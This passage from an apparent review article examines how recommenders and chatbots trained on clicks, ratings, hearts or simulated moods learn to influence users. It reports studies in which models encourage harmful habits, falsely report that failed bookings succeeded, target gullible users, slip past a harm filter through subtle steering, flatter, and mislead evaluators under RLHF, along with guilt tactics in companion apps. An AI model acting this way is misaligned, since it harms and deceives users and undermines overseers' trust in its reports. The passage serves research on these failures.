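Showing the strongly left-wing reader right-wing articles first can increase total clicks if the session is long enough. Suppose that each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, a figure invented for this example. Seven right-wing articles raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. They get only 0.7 clicks, but the 23 left-wing articles that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would get 12. In a session of ten articles, starting with seven right-wing ones would get about 3 clicks instead of 4. With these numbers, the strategy increases clicks only in sessions of 14 articles or more.

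Krueger and colleagues needed an outer loop to make myopic learners sacrifice present reward, but Kasirzadeh and Evans did not need one because their learner already credited early articles with later clicks. It learned much the same strategy each time they retrained it, and that strategy also worked on readers whose starting tastes had not appeared in training.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, but the recommender learned the strategy for exploiting it, which required inferring which side each reader was on and when to stop showing articles they disliked. The simulation made this unusually easy. Readers never closed the app after a run of articles they disagreed with, and polarised readers stayed polarised while the recommender kept getting clicks from them. On a real service, losing a few irritated readers could cancel the gain.

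Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever had earned the most clicks. It earned similar rewards. They find this more concerning, because the learner settled on polarising people when a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. The extra reward for deliberate polarisation was therefore small, so a modest change to the rules might have removed it. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the random articles came from the side the reader opposed and would have polarised them by accident.

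The definition of user tampering resembles the test of replacing a system's reasons one at a time. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where articles could not change readers. The long run of unpopular articles is hard to explain without user tampering, because a recommender that had already identified its reader as left-wing would gain nothing by showing her right-wing articles if they could not polarise her.

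### Chatbots that carry advertising

A chatbot writes new text for each user, whereas a news app chooses from articles that other people wrote. If a chatbot also shows ads, one company therefore produces both the text around each ad and the system that selects the ad.

Advertising in AI products is now a large business. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT at the start of 2026 (KESQ, *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October the programme covered 89 countries, and OpenAI had reported revenue equivalent to $1 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The advertisements appear on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Google also sells advertising in its AI answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate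 In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports shopping data on the number of advertisements in ChatGPT, in Google's AI Overviews, which summarises search results, and in Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation.

OpenAI uses a language model to match advertisements to conversations. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what a user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers. EconoTimes adds that the system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching advertisements, and has a language model nominate candidates. If the system does no more than this, it is state targeting, because it responds to a state the user is already in. For example, a user who has spent ten minutes asking about back pain and office chairs has already shown that she might buy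 a chair.

OpenAI's design separates the system that chooses advertisements from the one that writes replies, so that a delay in choosing one does not hold up the answer. The separation also means that the auction does not change an answer to suit the winning advertiser.

Training could teach an answering model to worry users even if the model runs on separate software from the ad auction and has no access to it. If a company kept whichever version of the model brought in more advertising revenue, it could select for answers that leave users worried about their backs, just as a publisher could select for unsettling articles. The same could happen if the model's reward included a measure that rises with advertising revenue, such as time spent in the app. To rule this out, an outside auditor would need to know how the company scores its answering models and chooses between them, as well as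 how the auction works.

Better measurement would make such selection easier. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI announced more tools and partnerships for tracing what people do after they see an advertisement in ChatGPT, which it says reaches 1.2 billion people a week. Advertisers want these tools to find out whether their money is well spent, but the resulting records could also let a learning algorithm credit an answer with a later purchase. Collecting these records doesn't imply that OpenAI trains its answering models on them.

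Advertisements could also appear inside the answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalised product recommendations into its replies, and tested it on 179 people. Some participants used a version without advertisements, others a version with labelled advertisements, and others a version with unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the advertising, and they rated the replies with unlabelled advertisements more highly. When told about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. Those who wanted to change their privacy settings tried to do so by asking the chatbot rather than using the disclosure provided for that purpose.

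The researchers designed this chatbot to advertise, so the study doesn't show whether training would lead a chatbot to do so on its own. Its setup also differed from ChatGPT's, where advertisements are selected separately. But the study suggests that the timing of ratings matters here too, because ratings given before people learn about the advertising would push training towards hidden advertisements, while ratings given afterwards might push it the other way.

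## Language models trained on users' ratings and emotions

Users rate chatbot replies for free, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and their ratings reflect their own wishes instead of a paid annotator's guidelines. Developers therefore have good reasons to train on these ratings, but they also have reason for caution because a person rates a reply after it has affected them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what such training can teach a language model. They focused on gameable feedback, which a model can make positive by harming or misleading the person who gives it.

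### Four settings and one training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group, then used the new version in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message.

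They built four settings, divided into 28 narrower ones such as gambling or flight booking, with about 128,000 opening messages in total.

| Setting | Situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | 2 | Hide the failure, or put the user off booking |
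| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their views | 1 | Agree, however extreme the views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model praised the plan. Nobody had told the model to try such replies. It produced milder versions through random sampling, and training reinforced the ones that users rated highly. The researchers found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A model trained only on the advice setting also lied about bookings.

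Most of this behaviour doesn't require the model to change the user's state before the rating. A therapy user who already wants to gamble rates a reply highly if it approves of gambling, so the model only has to recognise the wish and approve of it. Similarly, it can agree with political opinions the user already holds. In the advice setting, however, the reply changes what the user does next, which affects a later rating.

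### Advice that raises the next rating

In one of the advice conversations, a user has had a stressful time at work, and a colleague has suggested online bingo as a way to unwind. The user asks the model whether it is safe or could lead to a gambling problem. After the model replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to play after reading the reply, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. A user who plays has a good time, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.

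Training scores each whole conversation by its average rating and treats every reply in a high-scoring conversation as a good example. The opening advice therefore gets credit for a rating the user gives later, in a state the advice helped produce.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user rates a cautious reply 7 and an encouraging one 6. The encouraging reply raises the chance that they play bingo from 20% to 80%. Users who have played rate the next reply 9, and those who haven't rate it 6. The next reply's average rating is then 6.6 after caution and 8.4 after encouragement, so the conversation averages 6.8 with caution and 7.2 with encouragement. A learner that counted only the first rating would stay cautious, but one trained on the conversation average would learn to encourage.

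In the experiment, training greatly increased how often users went ahead with the harmful act, and the model learned not to mention the act's drawbacks. This part of the study comes closest to state shaping, but it also rests on the least realistic assumption, which is that harmful acts reliably lead to a pleasant experience and better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. They add that a model might learn to encourage only the people most likely to enjoy themselves in the short term. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a test in the therapy setting.

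A second difficulty is that the first reply's own rating also counts towards the average, so encouragement may have raised the average partly because users liked hearing it. Holding the later rating constant and training again, as in the earlier test of the news app, would show whether the model learned to encourage users because of that later rating.

### When one user in fifty is gameable

At first, every user in the therapy setting rewarded the model for approving of a harmful habit. Many real people would prefer an honest answer, so the researchers mixed these "gameable" users with others who rewarded good advice, and gave the model a short description of each person. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

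Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users. It behaved appropriately with the great majority of the others, so its average rate of harm stayed low.

Suppose that encouraging a habit gains a model 4 rating points from a gameable user and loses it 2 from anyone else. If the model estimates the probability that a user is gameable as p, encouraging the habit raises its expected rating when 4p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/3. If 2% of users are gameable, the model needs a clue about 25 times as common among gameable users as among the rest to raise the odds from 2 to 98 to the required 1 to 2. A note that a user believes whatever the chatbot tells them could easily be that informative.

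The clue that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In a further test, half the users were gameable, and their descriptions differed from the others only in saying that they liked red rather than blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the descriptions called people gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

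In another experiment, both groups of users had identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with other users, who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior, because it mistook them for gameable users.

This is close to state targeting because the model selects people who are already receptive, although gullibility lasts much longer than a mood. A model that could also make people more receptive would depend less on finding those who already were.

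The researchers looked for the model's reasons by giving it a private scratchpad to plan its reply in. There, the model nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that it should validate a drug user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. This is weak evidence of a plan to secure a later response, because the researchers had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

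### Safety data and a filter

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public collections of good and bad replies. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The safety training did improve the models' scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that it had prevented the harm.

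The other was a filter that used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best.

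Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through. In booking and advice, the filter missed much of the harm because the model steered people subtly.

In the booking task, the model trained without a filter learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error counted as deception, but it still let these conversations through.

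The new behaviour is closer to state shaping than the lie was. A user who believes the lie still wants the flight, but one who begins to doubt the trip has less reason to mark the chatbot down for not booking it. The steering might also have worked by changing the subject, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. But a filter designed to catch false statements will probably miss a question that makes a person want something less.

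These results come from conversations in which the model gave one or two replies. The researchers also tried training over up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than the short version. They attributed this to a weakness in their training method. The experiments therefore don't test slower strategies, such as winning someone's trust over a week before asking for anything.

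### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users regardless of how the chatbots are trained. Controlled tests on a live service are better evidence of the training's effects.

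*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which Meta ran on its own chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and also stay longer.

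The team trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. It then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted at 0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million real messages from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
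|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100, but it is a clear effect on real people, well beyond what chance would explain. The paper also says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Safety scores fell too, by similar amounts in both heart-trained versions.

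The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues explain that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and that replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The prediction model had learned this pattern, so the chatbot could raise its reward by saying goodbye.

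Farewells may have increased because the prediction model treated a sign of a satisfied user as a cause of satisfaction. This is a simpler explanation than state shaping, in which the chatbot brings about the moment when people feel like giving a heart. Farewells also can't account for much of the 28% increase in hearts. They rose by about two percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, that would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a change of tone is most likely to affect how someone feels.

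The prediction model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns down a request, even when it is right to do so. Removing such examples from the training data made little difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

This experiment scored each reply on its own, given the conversation so far, so an early reply got no credit for a heart that came later. Han and colleagues would like to extend the method to retention and trust, though they warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single reply. If the extension worked, training would reward the chatbot for how people felt days later.

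### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

In its account of the episode, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests had looked good before the launch, and users in a small live test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company decided to go ahead.

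OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. A user may have rated a flattering reply highly because they preferred it, or because it put them in a mood to rate anything highly, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that padded its answers with compliments. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings which is right.

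### When the simulated user's mood is the reward

Some researchers now reward a model directly for how the user feels. They mostly want chatbots that can comfort someone in distress or calm an angry customer. They train on simulated users because software can produce a mood score after every reply, whereas real people would soon tire of being asked for one.

RLVER, a training method published in 2025, rewards a chatbot according to the emotions of the simulated users it talks to. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *MICA*, its main limitation is that it reduces a whole conversation to one score. If the user ends up happier, a reply that upset them gets as much credit as one that calmed them.

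*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores single replies instead. Its chatbot, which helps people with tasks such as booking a hotel, drafts several replies to the same message. The simulator predicts the user's emotional reaction to each draft, scored as 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. Training then rewards each draft for how far its score is above the average, which the researchers call the emotion advantage, so no draft is rewarded if they all score the same.

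When Feng and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for emotion alone, the simulated users' average mood rose from 0.34 to 0.40, but the share of conversations in which they got what they had asked for fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. The chatbot also left out or invented more details. The same reward improved both mood and task success on a Phi model of similar size, so the harm isn't inevitable. When the researchers rewarded the Llama version for both emotion and task success, success rose to 58.0%, but mood, at 0.35, was only slightly better than before this training.

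### Working through one reward

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for the whole conversation with a score for each reply. Its simulator tracks two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the strength of the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship, which covers the user's trust and willingness to keep talking. Each scene has a starting point, a realistic target and a point that counts as failure.

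Suppose a customer demands a refund that the chatbot isn't allowed to give. She starts with anger at 80 and trust at 20. The target is anger at 30 and trust at 50, and failure is anger at 100 and trust at 0. After three replies, her anger is 60 and her trust is 35. The conversation's score on each measure is the share of the distance to the target that she has covered:

anger: (80 − 60)/(80 − 30) = 0.4

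trust: (35 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 0.5

The average of the two is 0.45. If she had moved towards failure, the score would have been the share of the distance to failure that she covered, with a minus sign.

Training runs each scene several times and compares the scores. If the average across all the runs is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.2, this conversation's score of 0.45 is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.2 = 1 standard deviation above average, so each of its three replies gets a credit of 1.

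The method then adjusts each reply's credit. It scores each reply by averaging the fall in anger and the rise in trust, then dividing by 100. It subtracts the conversation's average score and multiplies the result by 15 to make the adjustment large enough to matter.

| Reply | Change in anger | Change in trust | Reply's score | Adjustment | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +5 | 0.075 | +0.25 | 1.25 |
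| 2 | +5 | 0 | −0.025 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −15 | +10 | 0.125 | +1.00 | 2.00 |

The adjustments add up to zero, so they only move credit between replies. The second reply made the customer angrier, and training discourages it even though the conversation went well.

On a scale from −100 to 100, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from −22.4 to 22.4 with these adjustments, but only to −4.9 without them. When the researchers tested the fully trained model with a simulator from another company, it scored 16.6. The model had therefore learned something that works on more than one simulated user, though part of the gain was specific to the simulator used in training.

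The benchmark also covers scenes like the refund, where the chatbot has to hold a boundary under pressure. All 15 models tested before this training scored below zero on these scenes, meaning that users felt worse at the end than at the start. The trained 8-billion-parameter model barely reached 0.2. The scoring formula has no separate term for whether the chatbot held the boundary, so a model that gave in might score well unless the simulator's instructions made the customer react badly to that. Meta had a similar problem with hearts and refusals.

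### Replies that help later

The adjustment in EIBench depends on how the user feels immediately after a reply, but a good question may be uncomfortable at first and help only later. Zhang and colleagues designed MICA to credit such replies.

The simulator describes the user's unmet needs with three numbers, which together give the user's distance from having every need met. A reply's immediate reward is the amount by which it shortens that distance. Its total reward also includes the immediate rewards of later replies, multiplied by 0.95 for each further turn. Suppose the model asks a question that moves the user 1 unit further away, but the user's answer allows the next reply to bring them 4 units closer. The question's immediate reward is −1, but its total reward is −1 + 0.95 × 4 = 2.8. MICA puts the immediate and total rewards on comparable scales and gives them equal weight.

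Zhang and colleagues trained small models on conversations of up to 15 turns and larger ones on up to 30. One small model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 15.7 to 58.2. The instability that Williams and colleagues encountered at ten steps is therefore no longer a good reason to think that models can't be trained to influence a person over a long conversation. But MICA has an important advantage, because its simulator scores every reply, while real users rarely give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

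In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) reward replies that help users think more clearly as well as replies that bring emotional relief. Their simulator assumes that people take in guidance best when they are moderately aroused. Comfort therefore counts for more when a user is very agitated or very flat, and guidance counts for more in between. The method scores a reply by continuing the simulated conversation and measuring how much the user's thinking and emotional state have improved. The best version continues it for two turns.

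A version that rewarded only emotional relief did worse than the full method, even on the measure of emotion. Bo and colleagues also report that simulated users scored 88.9 for emotional improvement with the full method and 74.0 with RLVER. The simulator that produced these scores also supplied the full method's training reward, so the scores are better evidence that the method learned its task than that it would comfort a person.

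*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict, after each reply, how the user's needs and emotions will change. Another model rewards it for plausible predictions. A reward-seeking model would need an ability like this to shape users' states. EmoLLM doesn't use the ability that way, but developers who want more considerate chatbots are now training it deliberately.

### Feelings as a goal and as a means

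These systems are rewarded for the user's feeling itself, whereas state shaping uses the feeling as a means to some other measured outcome. The same sentence from a chatbot can serve either purpose.

Suppose a hotel's chatbot apologises warmly to a guest before offering her a room. The apology adds just as much reward after she has booked if the chatbot is rewarded for her mood, but adds none once the booking is certain if it is rewarded for the booking. Bo and colleagues' method falls between these cases because it rewards relief itself but can also credit a soothing reply for clearer thinking two turns later. Most people would accept that, as they would accept a teacher getting a class interested before a test.

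A chatbot trained to improve a simulated user's mood may not learn to improve real users' moods in a product, because the simulator provides a mood score and a company would have to infer real people's feelings from what they type. The chatbot could then earn its reward by getting people to write cheerful messages, whether or not they felt cheerful, just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

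A company could also use a chatbot's emotional skills to sell things. EIBench includes scenes in which the chatbot speaks first and tries to build rapport with someone it has never met, and training more than doubled the small model's score on them. The reward in those scenes covers only rapport. If a hotel kept whichever version of such a model brought in the most bookings, it would be selecting for rapport that leads people to book.

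## Whether learned influence works on real people

A chatbot that has learned to soothe or unsettle simulated users may have little effect on real ones. State shaping works in a product only if the system's messages change people's state, the changed state alters what they do next, and the system learns during training to send those messages without anyone asking for them. Most experiments on people test only some of these conditions, and in most of them the researchers decided in advance how the system would influence participants.

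### Moods on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread through the feed (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). The software hid some posts with positive words from one group of users and some posts with negative words from another. Depending on the user, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

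Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 10 fewer positive words per 10,000 and 4 more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 7 fewer negative words per 10,000 and 6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects were 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a random user from the control group would write more positively than a random user who saw fewer positive posts about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper reports an effect of only 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but that may be a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01.

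Users wrote more positive words when their feeds showed fewer negative posts. Kramer and colleagues conclude that the feed changed how users felt, and they argue that simple copying cannot explain the increase. But copying might explain it, because a feed with fewer negative posts has a larger share of positive ones, and people can copy the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different.

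Even if the whole effect was a change in mood, an advertising system could gain little from it. Suppose improving a reader's mood by one standard deviation would raise her chance of clicking from 1% to 1.1%. An improvement of 0.02 standard deviations would raise it only to 1.002%, and by the earlier formula a news app would need about 400 million readers per group to detect that. Kramer and colleagues point out that their intervention was slight, and that small effects add up across a huge network. An article chosen for its emotional force might well change a reader's mood more than omitting a few posts did.

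Researchers chose which posts to hide, so the experiment didn't test whether an optimizer would have hidden them. It did measure how much users wrote, which a platform might train its feed algorithm to increase. Users whose feeds hid positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than the control group, and those whose feeds hid negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Such an algorithm might therefore learn to keep emotional posts, although people may simply have more to say about them.

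### Curiosity at the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and users often say goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the chatbots reply. GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, neediness or similar tactics to delay the user, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. No replies from the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used these tactics.

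The audit observed these tactics but could not establish where they came from. The companies may have instructed the chatbots to keep users talking or trained them to increase engagement, or the underlying models may have been imitating clingy lovers in fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. If characters that delay goodbyes become popular because people spend longer with them, users' choices could act as an outer loop that selects for the tactic.

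To measure the effect of the tactics, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six fixed replies taken from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
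| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint produced more than fourteen times as many messages as the ordinary farewell. It comes closest to state shaping because it makes the user curious, and that curiosity prompts the next message. In participants' ratings of how they had felt, curiosity accounted statistically for the extra engagement after the hint, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every type of manipulative reply. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement.

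Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have concluded that they were curious because they had stayed. But their messages during the conversation support the curiosity explanation. De Freitas and colleagues read 50 of the conversations that continued after the hint, and in every one the participant had shown curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot was going to say.

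Much of the other engagement was reluctant. In all the continued conversations the researchers read, about three-quarters of participants said again that they were leaving, and many stayed only to be polite. A system rewarded for messages would be rewarded for those repeated goodbyes too. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, so a reward that also covered users' behaviour over the following months might discourage these tactics.

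### Assistants with a hidden aim

Other researchers have told a language model what to get people to choose and let it decide what to say. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three assistants and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, while the other two had instructions to covertly steer people towards a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

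In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial decisions, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. The figure for the helpful assistant is 28% in the paper's results section and 36% in its abstract, both well below the rate with the manipulative assistants.

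The assistant with the list tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about money. But overall, it shifted people's preferences no more than the assistant without the list did. The experiment shows that an instructed model can change people's stated preferences, but not whether changes in mood contributed. The participants also had nothing at stake, which may have made them more willing to follow advice.

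In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative replies from AI assistants with neutral ones. Most found the manipulative assistants helpful. They often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness, and some preferred a manipulative reply because it was comforting. If users rate such replies the same way, training on their ratings will do little to reduce manipulation.

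Google DeepMind ran a much larger study on its Gemini 3 Pro model, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, investment and health. About a third of them read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

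Participants then made choices they believed would affect their pay, such as giving up part of a bonus to support a cause or try a food supplement. On investment, both versions of the model changed beliefs and choices more than the cards did. The results on policy were more mixed. The model had the least effect on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing beliefs less than the cards did.

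In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it did not. These rates are approximate, because the language model that counted the tactics agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. The versions with and without these instructions usually had similar effects on participants. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. The model may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting, so this correlation does not prove that fear backfires. It still gives some reason to doubt that a system trained on people's choices would end up using the tactics that look most manipulative.

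### An adversary that learned to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a system to influence people's choices. They first trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice, using records of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. The network keeps a running summary of what the person has done and seen. Its penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

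The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated person. They used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to control what the simulated person saw, rewarding it when that person behaved as they wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with real people. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new participants recruited online.

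| Task | People whose records trained the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target square, against 50% by chance |
| Responding to signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors each, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than random play did |

In the choice between squares, participants tried to find rewards, while the adversary placed the rewards to steer them toward one target square. It had to place exactly 25 on each square, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more. It first put a run of rewards on the target. Once a participant had settled on that square, it placed the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose it. If someone picks the left square 80% of the time, a reward on the right has only a 20% chance of being found. In simulations,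 the adversary also placed rewards on the other square when the simulated person was likely to return to the target after an unrewarded choice.

In the second task, participants had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare signals. It spread them through the session but put more near the end, when people in the earlier records had made more mistakes. This is mostly state targeting, because it exploits tiredness or habit that would have developed anyway. The adversary had no information about how the particular participant was responding, but it still caused 23% more errors.

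The investment task is the clearest case of state shaping. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to repay. The adversary was rewarded for the money it kept. It learned to make large repayments early, which encouraged participants to invest, and then to repay much less.

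An invented example shows how this benefits the adversary. A participant sends 10 units, which become 30, and the adversary gives up 15 by repaying half. If she then sends 4 more units than she otherwise would in each later round, the adversary receives 12 more per round. By keeping 9 of those 12, it recovers the 15 units in two rounds.

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for earning money, not for winning trust. In the last round, with no later investment to gain, it repaid nothing. This is close to the test of removing the later response and checking whether the earlier action disappears. The researchers measured trust only by how much participants invested, so they can't tell whether participants felt trust or calculated that the partner would keep repaying them. They also trained a version to equalize both sides' earnings. It repaid more, and participants invested more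 as the game went on.

In this study, a strategy trained using only a model built from old records worked on real people. The recommender described earlier also learned from old records to shift tastes, but it interacted only with simulated users. However, Dezfouli and his co-authors used tiny payments and tightly controlled tasks, and in the first two tasks they rewarded the steering itself. A chatbot in a product has many ways to earn its reward other than steering users, and these may be easier to learn.

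### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for influence that nobody had asked for. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high scores from an automatic stand-in for human judgement. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, with more pay for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program.

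| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

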